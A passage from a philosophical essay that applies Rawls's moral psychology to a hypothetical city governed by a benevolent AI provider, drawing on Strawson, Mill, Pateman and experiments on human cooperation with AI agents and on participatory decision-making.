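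Frequent overruling would be more damaging, especially if nobody could predict it. Whichever side lost a vote would have a reason to appeal to the provider, and influencing the provider would soon be more useful than persuading the neighbours. Members would prepare less carefully for meetings that settled nothing. They would also find it harder to tell who had failed them, since a committee that treated an applicant badly could claim the provider would have blocked anything better.

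The provider could avoid most of this by stating in advance when it would intervene, for example only to stop discrimination or prevent danger, and then keeping to that. The members would then know which decisions were theirs. They would hold this authority by permission, and some committees would still avoid proposals they expected the provider to dislike. But many associations have done well with less independence than that, and the second law does not require an association to be sovereign.

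### Resentment when complaint has no effect

The man in the wheelchair may feel resentment at losing the flat, and his neighbours may feel indignation on his behalf. Rawls thinks that people who are attached to those they cooperate with in a just scheme are bound to have these feelings when others act unfairly. *Freedom and Resentment*, a 1962 lecture by the British philosopher P. F. Strawson, examines them. If somebody treads on my hand by accident while trying to help me, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but I will resent it only in the second case. Strawson concluded that when we resent an injury, we are responding to the will behind it and demanding that other people show us some good will. He contrasted resentment with the "objective" attitude we take towards someone we regard as a problem to manage, treat or train. We may fight or negotiate with such a person, but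 we don't reason with him as one of us.

The American philosopher Stephen Darwall developed the idea in *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006). On his account, to resent someone is to address a demand to him. The person making the demand assumes that he has the standing to make it, and that the other person can recognise it as justified and hold himself to it.

Neither account requires the complaint to succeed. A king who burns petitions could answer them but chooses not to, so his subjects have good reason to resent him. The same is true of a family or a company board that rules through an AI system. Their subjects cannot hold them to account but still have the standing to demand fair treatment, and resentment is one way to assert that standing.

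If the AI system itself rules, it is unclear whether it can receive a demand. A system that can understand an objection, accept it as a reason and change its conduct does much of what Darwall requires, but philosophers disagree about whether it would hold itself to anything or only behave as if it did. If it can't receive a demand, then resenting it is a mistake, and the sensible course would be to take the objective attitude and repair it like a faulty lift, but its subjects would be unable to do so.

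We can only guess at the effects on their feelings over a lifetime. People who complain for years without result may become resigned and regard the provider's decisions much as they regard the weather. They may also turn their anger on people nearby, such as the clerk who delivers the decision or the nurse who got the flat. In the consulting city, resentment would keep more of its purpose because complaints sometimes succeed there. In all three versions, subjects could sustain their indignation by voicing it in public.

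A complete absence of resentment would be a bad sign. If the provider broke a promise and none of its subjects felt wronged, they evidently had not treated it as an associate they relied on to do its part. They might revere it or have stopped expecting anything of it.

### Experiments on reciprocity towards machines

Researchers have used games played for money to test whether people return an AI system's cooperation. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine experiments with almost 2,000 participants, who knew whether their partner was a human or an AI agent. In one game, Trust, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or let the second player decide. The second player can then give both players 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. Among second players, 75 per cent shared the points when a human had trusted them, but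 only 34 per cent did when an AI agent had. Yet 83 per cent had predicted that an AI agent would cooperate, compared with 79 per cent for a human partner.

In a game in which a player who betrays a cooperative partner also loses points, 80 per cent of participants cooperated with the AI and 86 per cent with a human, a difference that could be due to chance. So they were not simply trying to beat the machine. The researchers also designed a game in which the partner takes a risk for the participant's sake and can gain nothing by it. Of the 49 people whom a human had treated this way, 43 per cent returned the kindness, compared with 22 per cent of the 51 whom an AI had treated this way. Those who took advantage of the AI also felt less guilty than those who took advantage of a human.

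This is close to a direct test of the second law, because the partner had visibly done its part and the participant stood to gain by not doing his. Karpus and colleagues suggest that people cooperate with one another because each recognises that the other is giving something up, but that people may think a machine gives nothing up and merely does what its objective requires. If this explanation is right, the provider has a problem that good conduct can't solve, because it appears to give nothing up when it keeps its promises.

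The result does not hold everywhere. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared 600 people in Japan with 604 from the earlier American experiments. Some played Trust, and the others played the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both players choose at the same time. Each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both betray. The table gives the share of people who cooperated.

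| Game and country | With a human | With an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (second player), United States | 75% | 34% |
| Trust (second player), Japan | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, United States | 49% | 36% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, Japan | 41% | 42% |

On a scale from 0 to 6, Japanese participants who had exploited an AI agent rated their guilt at 2.5 on average, and Americans rated theirs at 0.7. Guilt may explain the difference in behaviour, but the study shows only a correlation. It also had just a 23 per cent chance of detecting a gap between the treatment of humans and AI as small as the one observed in Japan, so people there may exploit machines slightly more than they exploit humans. The evidence for a difference between Japan and the United States in the Trust game is stronger. It suggests that people's indifference to machines depends partly on where they live, and children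 who grew up in the city might not share it.

Single-round games leave out most of what makes people associates, such as a shared history and the chance to talk. Experiments with repeated play have had mixed results. *Exploiting the machine* (Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025) found no difference in cooperation with human and artificial partners in single rounds, but less cooperation with artificial ones in repeated play, even though the artificial agent was acting on behalf of a human. Communication seems to help. In *When communicative AIs are cooperative actors* (2023), about 60 to 80 per cent of participants cooperated with a partner that proposed cooperation and kept to it, whether the partner was human or AI.

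The most informative of these experiments for the city is Anwar and Georgalos's *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), in which 234 people played repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, most of them against the language model GPT-5.2. Without conversation, people cooperated with the model in 49 per cent of rounds. A chat before the first round raised this to 84 per cent. When players could chat before every round, they cooperated about 8 percentage points more with the model than others did with a human, although the gap was no longer statistically significant by the last three games.

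But people seem to have cooperated differently with humans and with the model. The most common strategy with humans was tit-for-tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying the partner's last move. An estimated 40 per cent of players used it with humans, and none did with the model. An estimated 40 per cent cooperated with the model whatever it did, compared with 15 per cent with a human. Anwar and Georgalos warn that these strategies are hard to tell apart because there was so little betrayal. The model also rarely betrayed anyone first, so its partners had little occasion to retaliate. If the estimates are right, people held human partners to the terms of cooperation but simply relied on the model. The provider's subjects might likewise cooperate with it all their lives without treating it as an associate who owes them something.

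People may cooperate less with an AI that is too generous. In *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024), 1,152 people interacted with AI agents that had selfish, cooperative or fair personalities. Only the fair agents drew as much cooperation as humans did, even though these agents occasionally broke their promises. A ruler that provided everything and expected nothing might therefore get less cooperation from its subjects than one that asked for a fair contribution.

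These games usefully test whether people return a favour when they would gain by not returning it. But in the most striking results the AI is at the participant's mercy, whereas in the city the people are at the AI's. A subject of the AI is more like the first player in Trust, who leaves the outcome to his partner. People in that role trusted AI and human partners at similar rates, 78 and 74 per cent respectively. Across the games, however, those who cooperated with an AI more often gave self-interested reasons, while those who cooperated with a human more often mentioned mutual benefit. Self-interested cooperation belongs in the row for reward in the table of allegiances.

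The participants also played for a few dollars or pounds, against a partner they had just met and would soon leave. Nobody has run an experiment on people who have depended on an AI ruler since birth. Decades of reliable care might produce gratitude that a single session could not, or people might come to take the guaranteed income for granted. We can't infer from the games which is more likely.

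### From trust among subjects to allegiance to the city

The evidence on trust among the ruled is more encouraging. *Homo cooperans* (2026) reports a two-player experiment with 101,123 people in 125 countries, in which about two-thirds chose to cooperate. Those countries must include a good number whose people can't vote their rulers out, so willingness to cooperate with strangers probably doesn't depend on having a vote.

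The presence of an AI system needn't spoil this cooperation either. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) put people in groups of four, in which the fourth member was always a computer program. They told some groups that this member was a human and others that it was an AI. In each of ten rounds, players decided how much of 100 tokens to contribute to a common fund, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.5 and divided equally. The label changed people's contributions by less than 5 tokens, if it changed them at all. Contributions depended mainly on what the group and the players themselves had given in the previous round. The players saw only the group's total, as people usually do in a large public scheme. But the program was a fellow contributor with no power over the others, so the experiment doesn't show that people would cooperate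 in this way under an AI's rule.

The subjects can therefore reach the second stage in most of its forms. They can be good colleagues, neighbours and committee members, feel guilty when they let one another down, and resent it when others do. They could have something like an association, though a lopsided one, with a provider that consults them and binds itself to published rules, but not with a silent provider. In all three versions, they lack the full role of equal citizen, at least until the temporary provider hands over control. The part of that role they keep still has value, since they can speak up for a wronged neighbour or give honest evidence when the provider consults them.

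These local ties are less certain to grow into allegiance to the whole city. Rawls says that no citizen is a friend to all, so friendship can't hold a large society together. Friendship can still spread some way through overlapping memberships. A woman from the harbour cooperative who sings in a choir with a court clerk has a personal reason to think well of the court. But loyalty can also stop at the edge of the group. The members of a close-knit cooperative might keep the best flats for their friends, and a loyal team of engineers might divert the river because none wanted to let the others down.

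Where trust spreads, it will attach most easily to what the subjects run together. In the silent city, that means clubs, workplaces and housing cooperatives. In the temporary city, it comes to include the courts, the clinics and the budget, as more subjects help run them and others see them do it well. Subjects could become strongly attached to the city's people and institutions without becoming attached to the provider's right to rule. Their trust in one another might even weaken the provider's position, because it would help them act together when the provider wrongs one of them.

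## The morality of principles, and the argument that benevolent rule prevents it

Loyalty to friends is little help in a dispute between strangers. Suppose two districts, the harbour and the hill, both need the city's only team of flood engineers this winter, and a subject of the AI has no friends in either. If he still wants the team to go to the district with the fairer claim, he has reached what Rawls calls the *morality of principles*. People at this third stage act on principles of justice for their own sake, regardless of who approves. According to the simplest argument against benevolent AI rule, its subjects could never reach this stage, because a sense of justice develops only under just institutions. That argument is invalid, but a weaker version of it is defensible.

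### The third law

At the second stage, a person may understand the principles of justice but still follow them mainly because he is fond of his associates and wants their approval. Rawls's third psychological law describes how he comes to care about the principles themselves. He must first have developed his capacity for fellow feeling by forming the attachments that the first two laws describe, and his society's institutions must be just and publicly known to be just. He then acquires "the corresponding sense of justice" as he recognises that he and the people he cares for benefit from those institutions. When Rawls first states the law, he also describes the institutions as established and enduring, so a short period of justice would not be enough. He treats all three laws as tendencies that hold other things being equal.

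The laws all rest on *reciprocity*, the tendency to answer good will with good will, which Rawls calls a deep psychological fact. If people answered love with hate, or came to dislike those who treated them fairly, their communities would soon dissolve. In each law, a person acquires a new desire rather than making a bargain, as when a child comes to love her parents.

Rawls thinks people can grow attached to principles of justice because these principles settle how to serve people's interests when those interests conflict. Caring about the principles is therefore an extension of caring about people. Nobody could care about a pointless principle, such as a rule against looking at the sky on Tuesdays. Rawls also rejects the view that the highest motive is a desire to do right merely because it is right, since such a desire would resemble a preference for tea over coffee.

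How a person explains his guilt shows which stage he has reached. Suppose a subject collects a housing allowance for a flat that he secretly lets to somebody else. He feels authority guilt if he regrets disobeying a provider that has been good to him, association guilt if he regrets letting down the neighbours who trusted him, and *principle guilt* if he regrets taking more than his fair share at the expense of strangers on the waiting list. Rawls thinks that only principle guilt is guilt in the strict sense, because it is the only kind that the person explains by a principle of justice. Aguayo Westwood (2020), in *The role of the sense of justice in Rawls' theory*, asks why Rawls speaks of guilt at the first stage, given his view that a moral feeling requires a moral concept. "Guilt" may be the wrong word for what a small child feels, but the three explanations remain different. Friendship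 still matters at the third stage. The subject would feel worse if a friend were on the waiting list, and Rawls thinks he would also have done something worse, because he would have betrayed the friend's trust.

Shared principles can also unite people who will never be friends. They give the harbour and hill districts a common point of view from which to settle their dispute, for example by sending the engineers wherever the flood threatens more lives. The losing district can then see the decision as fair, and not merely as a victory for its rival. The provider could end the dispute just as quickly with a ruling, but if the districts accepted it simply because the provider had made it, only their ruler would unite them.

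### The simple argument and its flaw

The argument that benevolent rule prevents a sense of justice has five steps:

1. People acquire a sense of justice where institutions are just and everyone knows that they are.
2. Just institutions give everyone equal political liberty.
3. The provider denies its subjects equal political liberty.
4. The city's institutions are therefore not just.
5. Its subjects therefore acquire no sense of justice.

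The second step is Rawls's own view that all citizens should have an equal right to take part in making the laws they must obey, and to determine the outcome. He adds that the legislature must have real power to make law, and not be merely a forum where the executive explains its actions and finds out what the public feels. The consulting provider offers almost exactly that kind of forum.

A defender might resist the fourth step by appealing to Rawls's remarks on limits to majority rule, such as a bill of rights. If a limit reduces everyone's liberty equally, serves no purpose and does not come from any human agency, he calls the arrangement to that extent irrational rather than unjust. When an AI system rules, all humans lose the vote equally and no human takes it away. But Rawls was writing about constitutions under which everyone can still vote, and he had no reason to consider a ruler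 that acts deliberately without being human. A system that understands its subjects' claim to take part and refuses it is more like a king than a natural misfortune. In any case, the defence does not cover a family or a company board that rules through the system.

The argument goes wrong at the fifth step. The third law gives conditions that are sufficient for a sense of justice, other things being equal, but it doesn't follow that they are necessary. People might develop a sense of justice in some other way. So if the city's institutions are unjust, we can't infer from the third law whether its subjects will develop one.

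Rawls could not repair the argument by claiming that *only* just institutions produce a sense of justice, because that would imply that neither he nor his readers had one. Hetherington (2012), in *The Roles of Moral Psychology in the Philosophy of John Rawls*, identifies six roles for psychology in Rawls's theory, including explaining the sense of justice that people have now. They did not acquire it in a well-ordered society, since Rawls complained that constitutional governments had allowed inequalities of wealth far too great to be compatible with political equality.

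People have acquired a sense of justice under far worse institutions than the city's. Frederick Douglass was born into slavery in Maryland and became one of slavery's leading critics. His 1845 autobiography describes the deep affection between him and the enslaved men he secretly taught to read. Something like Rawls's first two stages may therefore have helped him develop a sense of justice, even though his society was unjust.

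Rawls believes that very few people fail to develop even a minimal sense of justice, and he blames such failures on unjust and impoverished circumstances or on chance. The city is not poor, and much of its daily life is fair. A subject may see the housing court protect his mother and a stranger under the same rule, and come to care about that rule. The third law would then be working within one institution, even though the society as a whole does not meet its conditions.

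### A sense of justice fitted to the provider's rule

The simple argument is also circular. Rawls's laws refer to just institutions, so no one can apply them without already having some conception of justice. He accepts that different conceptions give different versions of the laws, and he writes a utilitarian version himself. In it, people become friendly towards those who do their part in schemes that everyone knows to maximise total or average welfare.

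A defender of the city can do the same, arguing that where everyone knows that institutions provide well and equally for all, people who benefit along with those they love will come to want good and equal provision for its own sake. A critic who insists on Rawls's version assumes that justice includes the vote, which the defender denies.

Aguayo Westwood finds a different circularity, in Rawls's justification of his principles. Rawls treats the sense of justice as one of the conditions for justifying the principles, but later explains it as a product of the third law, which presupposes them. His solution is to separate the argument for choosing the principles from the argument that people could live by them. The city's critics could likewise argue first that justice requires the vote, and only then ask how people develop without it. But they would have to base the first argument on something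 other than the psychological laws.

Rawls keeps justice in the laws because people regard a ruler very differently depending on whether the whole arrangement is just and serves what they take to be their legitimate interests. He says this in reply to a proposal, of a kind he finds in the work of the sociologist George Homans, that people respect someone in authority more the more he uses his powers and leads them. If that were always true, the provider could win respect just by ruling actively. Rawls adds that people's beliefs about justice also influence their feelings. Subjects who wrongly believed that the provider's rule was just might therefore respond to it much as the third law describes.

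Whether the subjects would develop a sense of justice or only approve of good provision depends on what they want. One patient may praise the city's clinics because they cured him, but he would be just as pleased if they postponed a stranger's urgent operation to treat his sore knee, so he only approves of being provided for. His neighbour may think any order of treatment is right if the provider chose it, which is the morality of authority. A nurse may believe that the clinics should treat the sickest first, whoever they are. She can judge the manager, her own conduct and the provider's instructions by this principle, so she has the beginnings of a sense of justice, even if she has never thought about the right to vote.

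The nurse's conception of justice could be incomplete and still count as one. As Hetherington explains, Rawls thinks that anyone who understands the *concept* of justice sees the need for principles that draw no arbitrary distinctions between persons in assigning basic rights and duties, and that strike a proper balance between competing claims. People can disagree about which principles do this. Plato had a conception of justice, although Rawls rejects it. The nurse also would not be eccentric if she cared less about political rights than about the others. Rawls reports a classical liberal view that a good sovereign who respected freedom of conscience and upheld the rule of law would be far preferable to political liberty without those protections. He comments only that people seldom face this choice.

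"Obey the provider" can't be a principle of justice for Rawls, because principles must be general, so they can't contain proper names or descriptions rigged to pick out one individual. He rules out "Everyone is to serve Pericles' interests" for this reason. But a general principle can still apply to only one ruler. Rawls's example is John Locke's principle that a created being has a duty to obey its creator, which picks out God without naming him. A defender of the city might similarly propose that whoever governs most wisely and kindly ought to govern. Subjects who really held this principle would want the provider to step aside if a better system came along, and those who objected would be attached to the provider itself rather than to the principle.

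Subjects could therefore acquire a sense of justice suited to fair provision, most easily where the provider publishes its principles. It would not correspond to Rawls's own principles, because it would not include a desire for equal political liberty. But under the third law, the nurse could still eventually ask whether the provider's own position was fair.

### What strengthens a sense of justice

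A better argument against the city compares it with other societies. In a passage quoted by the blog Understanding Society (2008), Rawls calls one conception of justice more stable than another if it tends to produce a stronger sense of justice and the institutions it allows produce weaker temptations to act unjustly. The blog points out that this is partly sociology, so Rawls's claims about which conception is more stable depend on how people behave.

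Rawls thinks three things strengthen a sense of justice. The first is *unconditional care* for each person's good, which gives people a firmer sense of their own worth and makes them more ready to respond in kind. The second is a clear awareness of the *reasons* for the rules, which people gain through explanation, instruction and precise, convincing justifications. The third is the *example* of people who evidently accept the rules and whose lives and characters others admire, because they make justice attractive. A person can accept that these things matter without believing in equal political liberty. The argument can therefore avoid the circularity, and it need only claim that benevolent rule tends to produce a weaker sense of justice.

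Rawls applies the comparison to utilitarianism. Suppose a policy costs each of 1,000 farmers 50 crowns a month and gives each of 10,000 townspeople 10 crowns. The farmers lose 50,000 crowns in total and the townspeople gain 100,000. If a crown matters equally to everyone, a utilitarian will approve. But Rawls sees no reason why the farmers should feel friendly towards townspeople who accept the policy, especially if the townspeople argued for it by pointing to the larger total. The farmers would have to care enough about the townspeople's gain to bear the loss willingly, and Rawls thinks such sympathy is fairly rare. Some groups might therefore acquire little desire to act justly in the utilitarian sense.

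*Utilitarianism and Public Justification* raises a related worry that utilitarian governments will fail to win every reasonable citizen's support because they do not respect the separateness of persons. One person's gain can't make up for another's sacrifice the way a pleasant evening can make up for a dull afternoon in a single life. *Rawls's critique of utilitarianism* concludes that the principle of utility lacks the constraints needed to secure mutual recognition and a fair distribution of the social bases of self-respect. Rawls also thinks his own principles are clearer, because it is easier to tell whether someone has lost an equal liberty than whether unequal treatment has increased total welfare.

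Utilitarians can reply that firm rights might maximise welfare because people resent being sacrificed, in which case a utilitarian society would adopt such rights. Rawls himself calls his psychological theory "primitive" and claims only that his conception is stable enough, not that it is the most stable. Hetherington stresses that, by Rawls's own standards, the theory still needs much psychological and sociological research.

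The table extends Rawls's comparison to the three versions of the city. The entries for the city are inferences from his account, since nobody has observed such a place.

| Society | Unconditional care | Clear reasons | Admired examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under Rawls's principles | Strong: nobody may trade away a person's basic liberties for a larger total | Strong: the principles are public and breaches are fairly easy to see | Strong: citizens and officials live by the same principles |
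| Utilitarian | Weak for people who lose so that others can gain more | Moderate: the aim is public, but total welfare is hard to estimate | Mixed: people may admire those who make sacrifices, but few will want to copy them |
| Silent city | Moderate: everyone receives support, but can only infer that it will continue | Weak: the provider gives none | Moderate: subjects can admire neighbours and colleagues, but nobody in high office |
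| Consulting city | Moderate: published commitments help, but the provider can withdraw them | Fairly strong if subjects can check what the provider publishes | Moderate: subjects can also admire people who argue fairly in consultations |
| Temporary city | Moderate until the handover, then potentially strong | Fairly strong, and subjects learn to give reasons to one another | Increasingly strong as subjects run the courts, the clinics and the budget |

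The city isn't always worse than a utilitarian society. If the provider guaranteed every farmer a decent income and never took it away to enrich the townspeople, it would give the farmers more reason for good will than a utilitarian government would. But a provider might be utilitarian, and its subjects might not find out until a drought forced it to choose between them, with the silent provider's subjects finding out last.

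Good examples may also be hard to recognise if the provider enforces its rules too well. Weithman (2010), in *Why Political Liberalism?*, uses taxes to illustrate the problem. Each person may be tempted to cheat if he expects everyone else to pay, and even someone who wants to pay his share needs some assurance that others will pay theirs. A powerful sovereign of the kind Thomas Hobbes described could solve both problems by punishing cheats. Weithman calls the resulting stability *imposed*. He calls stability *inherent* if the institutions that put a conception of justice into practice generate their own support, partly by giving people a sense of justice.

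A provider that caught every false tax return could impose stability almost perfectly. But a subject who saw his neighbours pay could not then tell whether they paid out of fairness or only to avoid being caught, and Rawls's psychological laws depend on other people's intentions being evident. The provider could avoid this problem by inspecting only a few returns and keeping penalties light. Rawls also expects a just society to need some penalties, so that honest people needn't fear that others are cheating.

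In *Stability, Political and Conception*, Klosko distinguishes the ability of a conception of justice to generate its own support from the stability of political institutions. He reads Rawls as claiming that in a well-ordered society, political institutions will be stable if people follow the conception for its own sake. But institutions can also be stable without this support, because a provider with enough inspectors could keep the city stable for generations even if its people had no sense of justice.

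The differences in the table could grow over time. Rawls thinks that his three laws reinforce one another. A stronger sense of justice makes people more reliable associates, which increases trust, and people who are secure in their own worth are more likely to show their children love. He uses this to explain why a just society becomes more stable, but a weakening in one of these could weaken the others. If subjects doubted that their neighbours cared about fairness, they would trust them less and have less reason to care about fairness themselves. The city's cooperatives and choirs might prevent this decline by giving people other grounds for trust.

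### Care that the provider can withdraw

The guaranteed income lasts only as long as the provider chooses to pay it. Suppose two retired dockworkers, Ana and Ruth, each receive 900 crowns a month. Ana has a legal right to her pension and could sue if it stopped. Ruth's former employer has paid hers for twenty years but may stop whenever he likes. They can buy the same things, but Ruth has more reason to worry about staying on good terms with her benefactor. His record shows only how he has behaved so far, perhaps in years when he could easily spare the money. Rawls thinks people gain a secure sense of their own worth from the constant assurance that nobody may override their claims, and Ruth lacks that assurance.

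The two women also have different people to thank. Ruth will naturally be grateful to her employer. Ana's pension comes from a rule that her fellow citizens maintain for everyone, including people they will never meet, so her good will is more likely to extend to the rule and to those citizens. A benefit that its giver can withdraw at will may therefore both weaken the response that Rawls describes and direct it towards the giver, which would encourage a morality of authority.

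A defender can reply that reliable conduct is enough. No court can order a parent to love a child, yet children become secure through years of dependable care, and Rawls's first law requires no further guarantee. Constitutional rights are not permanent either, since Rawls accepts that a firm majority of voters can eventually get its way, if necessary by amending the constitution. Even Ana's pension lasts only as long as enough people will uphold it. If engineers could show that an AI ruler's aims were stable, its subjects might have better grounds for confidence than an unpopular minority has in a democracy.

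This reply largely answers the worry about security, at least for an AI system whose aims people could verify. It answers the worry about gratitude less well. However reliably Ruth's employer pays, she can only say that he has always been generous, while Ana can say that the money is hers by right. The comparison with constitutional rights is also imperfect. Voters who abolish a right that everyone shares lose it themselves, and those who opposed the change can campaign to restore it. The provider would lose nothing by stopping the income, and its subjects could not vote to restore it.

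The provider could reduce the problem without giving up power. It could publish exact rules for the income and let subjects sue any official who misapplied them. The courts already settle disputes between subjects, and the officials would be subjects too. Someone who won back three months' missing payments this way would have reason to value not only the provider's kindness but also the court and the rule it applied, even though the provider could still abolish both.

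## Whether people need practice in governing themselves

Someone can learn the offside rule from a book and still miss an offside in her first match as a referee. The same may be true of principles of justice. The provider's subjects could read and accept all its published principles without knowing what they require in a drought. If people master principles of justice only by having to apply them, benevolent AI rule would hold back its subjects' sense of justice by leaving them too little to decide.

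### Learning principles by applying them

Rawls makes a cautious version of this claim when he explains how people reach the morality of principles. He writes that politically interested citizens, legislators and judges constantly have to apply and interpret the standards of justice. For example, a councillor who divides a flood budget between the harbour and the hill has to consider both districts' points of view and find a reasonable balance between their claims. Sometimes she also has to ask what a fair constitution would let the council decide, or how an existing law applies to one flooded street. Rawls thinks people who keep doing this eventually master the principles and understand how they benefit everyone, which prepares them to care about the principles themselves.

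He doesn't claim that everybody must hold office. Subjects of the consulting provider do some of the councillor's work when they write objections to the budget, and even in the silent city friends can argue about it in a café. But neither group ever has to reach a decision, so their proposals don't have to fit within the budget.

Part of Rawls's discussion of the value of political participation supports rule by the provider. He notes that a ship's passengers let the captain steer because they believe he knows more and wants to arrive safely as much as they do. To the extent that government resembles this, Rawls says, political liberties matter less than the other liberties, and John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes might then be perfectly just. A defender of the city will say that the provider is such a captain, but Mill's proposal leaves everyone a vote. Rawls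 would also require proof that the people with less political liberty could accept the inequality because it protected their other liberties better.

Rawls then gives reasons for self-government beyond its good results. When people expect a citizen to vote, they also expect him to have political opinions. He has to weigh interests other than his own and explain his views by appealing to principles others could accept. Rawls follows Mill in thinking that without this education people may care about nobody outside their families and a narrow circle of friends, and come to see other citizens as rivals or obstacles. If so, the trust that develops in the city's choirs and housing cooperatives might never spread to the city as a whole. But Rawls makes these benefits conditional on equal political rights having their *fair value*, meaning that people with similar talents and motivation have roughly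 the same chance of political influence whatever their class.

Mill argued against benevolent rule in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). He imagined a ruler of superhuman mental activity managing all the affairs of a mentally passive people, and asked what sort of human beings would develop under him. He argued that most people will think hard about a public question only if their thinking might affect what happens. He also thought that feeling depends on action, so a person who has nothing to do for his country will not care about it. He concluded that people under such a ruler would turn to their private affairs, and that their understanding and sympathies would narrow. Unlike Kant's objection to paternal government, this is a prediction, so evidence can count against it.

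Mill also considered a despot who allows a free press and leaves local affairs to local people. He thought this arrangement could not last, because the public would form its own opinions and a majority would sometimes oppose the ruler. If the ruler gave way, he would stop being a despot and become a constitutional king whom nobody could remove. If he didn't, he would have to crush the opposition or live in permanent conflict with it. The arrangement Mill describes is very nearly that of the consulting city. But people who read a free press, form independent opinions and oppose their ruler are not mentally passive, even though they have no vote, so Mill's prediction of passivity fits the silent city much better than the consulting one.

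The political theorist Carole Pateman extended the argument to workplaces in *Participation and Democratic Theory* (1970). Most adults spend their working days either giving orders or taking them, and she thought this trains them for politics. She expected people who help run their workplace to become more confident that they can influence politics and less inclined to trust authority blindly. She used the term *pseudo-participation* for discussions that managers hold only to make workers accept a decision already taken. In *partial participation*, workers influence the decision but managers have the final say. In *full participation*, everyone involved has equal power to decide. The consulting provider offers partial participation at best, so it matters whether that gives people enough practice in governing themselves.

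### Experiments on having a say

Even brief, partial participation can change people's attitudes, as Wu and Paluck found in *Participatory practices at work change attitudes and behavior toward societal authority* (2020). Their main experiment took place in a textile factory in China, with 1,752 workers, nearly all women, in 65 sewing groups. Each group normally began the day with a 20-minute meeting at which the supervisor lectured on production and set every worker's target. Wu and Paluck randomly chose some groups to replace this meeting once a week for six weeks with one in which the supervisor stayed silent. A research assistant encouraged the workers to discuss problems in their work, and each worker then announced her own target. In the other groups, an assistant watched the usual lecture.

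Four weeks after the last meeting, the workers answered questions about authority in general, such as whether obedience is among the most important virtues that children should learn. The researchers also asked whether people mostly get what they deserve, and how much the workers took part in politics and family decisions. They then repeated the experiment with 172 administrative staff in 32 departments of an American university. This time the supervisors led the new meetings themselves, and the survey came after two weeks.

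| Average answer | Usual meetings | Participatory meetings |
|---|---|---|
| Factory: deference to authority (1–6) | 4.23 | 3.87 |
| Factory: belief that the world is just (1–6) | 4.10 | 3.86 |
| Factory: participation in politics (1–6) | 3.80 | 4.06 |
| Factory: participation in family and social life (1–6) | 4.41 | 4.54 |
| University: deference to authority (1–7) | 2.90 | 2.70 |
| University: belief that the world is just (1–7) | 4.18 | 3.93 |

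Wu and Paluck describe the changes as roughly one standard deviation, which is large for attitudes that many psychologists treat as fixed traits. In the factory, though, deference changed by only about a third of a point on the scale. The university result is much less certain. Adjusted for the staff's backgrounds, the estimated fall in deference was 0.44 points, but the data are compatible with anything from 0.03 to 0.85.

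The experiment counts against the view that people need power before they stop deferring. The new meetings took two hours in total, and the supervisors remained in charge afterwards. The workers learned nothing new about their jobs, so speaking up seems to have caused the change. A consulting provider could easily arrange meetings like these.

But workers can become less deferential without gaining a stronger sense of justice. A worker who no longer thinks that people get what they deserve may want to change that, or may conclude that she should look after herself. The survey also relied on workers' own reports of their political activity. The factory workers became more critical of authority in society, but more of them thought that their own factory's management cared about them and respected them. In the city, the authority that would hold the meetings also governs the society, so the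 meetings might make subjects less deferential, or simply fonder of that authority.

A different kind of experiment tests whether people cooperate better under a rule they have chosen. In *Institutions and Behavior*, Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010) had 276 students at Brown University play a Prisoner's Dilemma in groups of four. A player whose partner cooperated earned 50 points by cooperating too and 60 by betraying him. After ten rounds, the students voted on whether to impose a 12-point fine on anyone who betrayed a cooperating partner, which would leave the betrayer with 48 points, less than he would earn by cooperating. A computer then randomly either counted a group's votes or ignored them and chose for the group. The students knew which had happened.

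In the next round, 72 per cent cooperated where their group had chosen the fine and 50 per cent where the computer had imposed it. This comparison exaggerates the effect of voting, because groups that chose the fine contained more people who liked cooperating anyway. Dal Bó and colleagues therefore compared people who had voted the same way. Among supporters of the fine, 82 per cent cooperated when the group had chosen it and 58 per cent when the computer had imposed it. Among opponents, the figures were 41 and 42 per cent. Overall, they estimate that the fine raised cooperation by 50 percentage points when the group chose it, but would have raised it by only 36 points among the same mix of voters if the computer had imposed it.

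This suggests that people follow a rule more willingly if their own votes put it in place. But the students who didn't choose their rule had also voted, and the computer had overridden some of those votes at random. They may have cooperated less because they felt ignored. Nobody votes in the silent city, so nobody there has this grievance, and a provider with good reasons for its decisions is very different from a computer that decides at random. The groups were also tiny, so each vote counted for a lot.

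Later work makes the effect look less general. In *The Democracy Effect*, Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei confirmed the original result with a new statistical method but found no such effect in a new experiment where nobody's earnings depended on anyone else's effort. *Is There a Dividend of Democracy?* (Markussen and Tyran 2023) reviews cooperation experiments. Many of these studies report more cooperation under chosen rules, but a considerable number report no difference, and in some the outvoted minority cooperated less. The benefit seems greater in small groups and where people can talk. Voting can also increase cooperation even if it doesn't make anyone more committed to the rule, because when a group votes for a fine, the players learn that many of the others intend to cooperate.

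Markussen and Tyran report that in one experiment on mild fines, people in Switzerland cooperated more under rules they had voted for, while people in China cooperated more when the experimenters imposed the rules. People may therefore learn to respect votes by living with them. But the factory experiment suggests that habits of deference in China can shift within weeks, at least in what people say. Results from other countries don't show a clear split between democracies and autocracies. In Uganda, groups cooperated more when they had elected the person who could punish free riders than when the researchers had picked that person at random, and in Egypt, leaders who faced elections performed better than other leaders.

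Most people in any society live under rules that their predecessors made. In *Inherited Institutions*, Langenbach studied this by having one group of participants pass its rules on to another. The first generation cooperated more under a system of punishment it had voted for than under one imposed at random, but he found no positive effect of the vote in the second generation. If this holds outside the laboratory, the city's founders wouldn't help the provider much by voting to install it, because their grandchildren would have had no part in the choice. Citizens of a democracy also couldn't rely on an old vote on their constitution and would have to go on making rules themselves.

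### People raised under unaccountable governments

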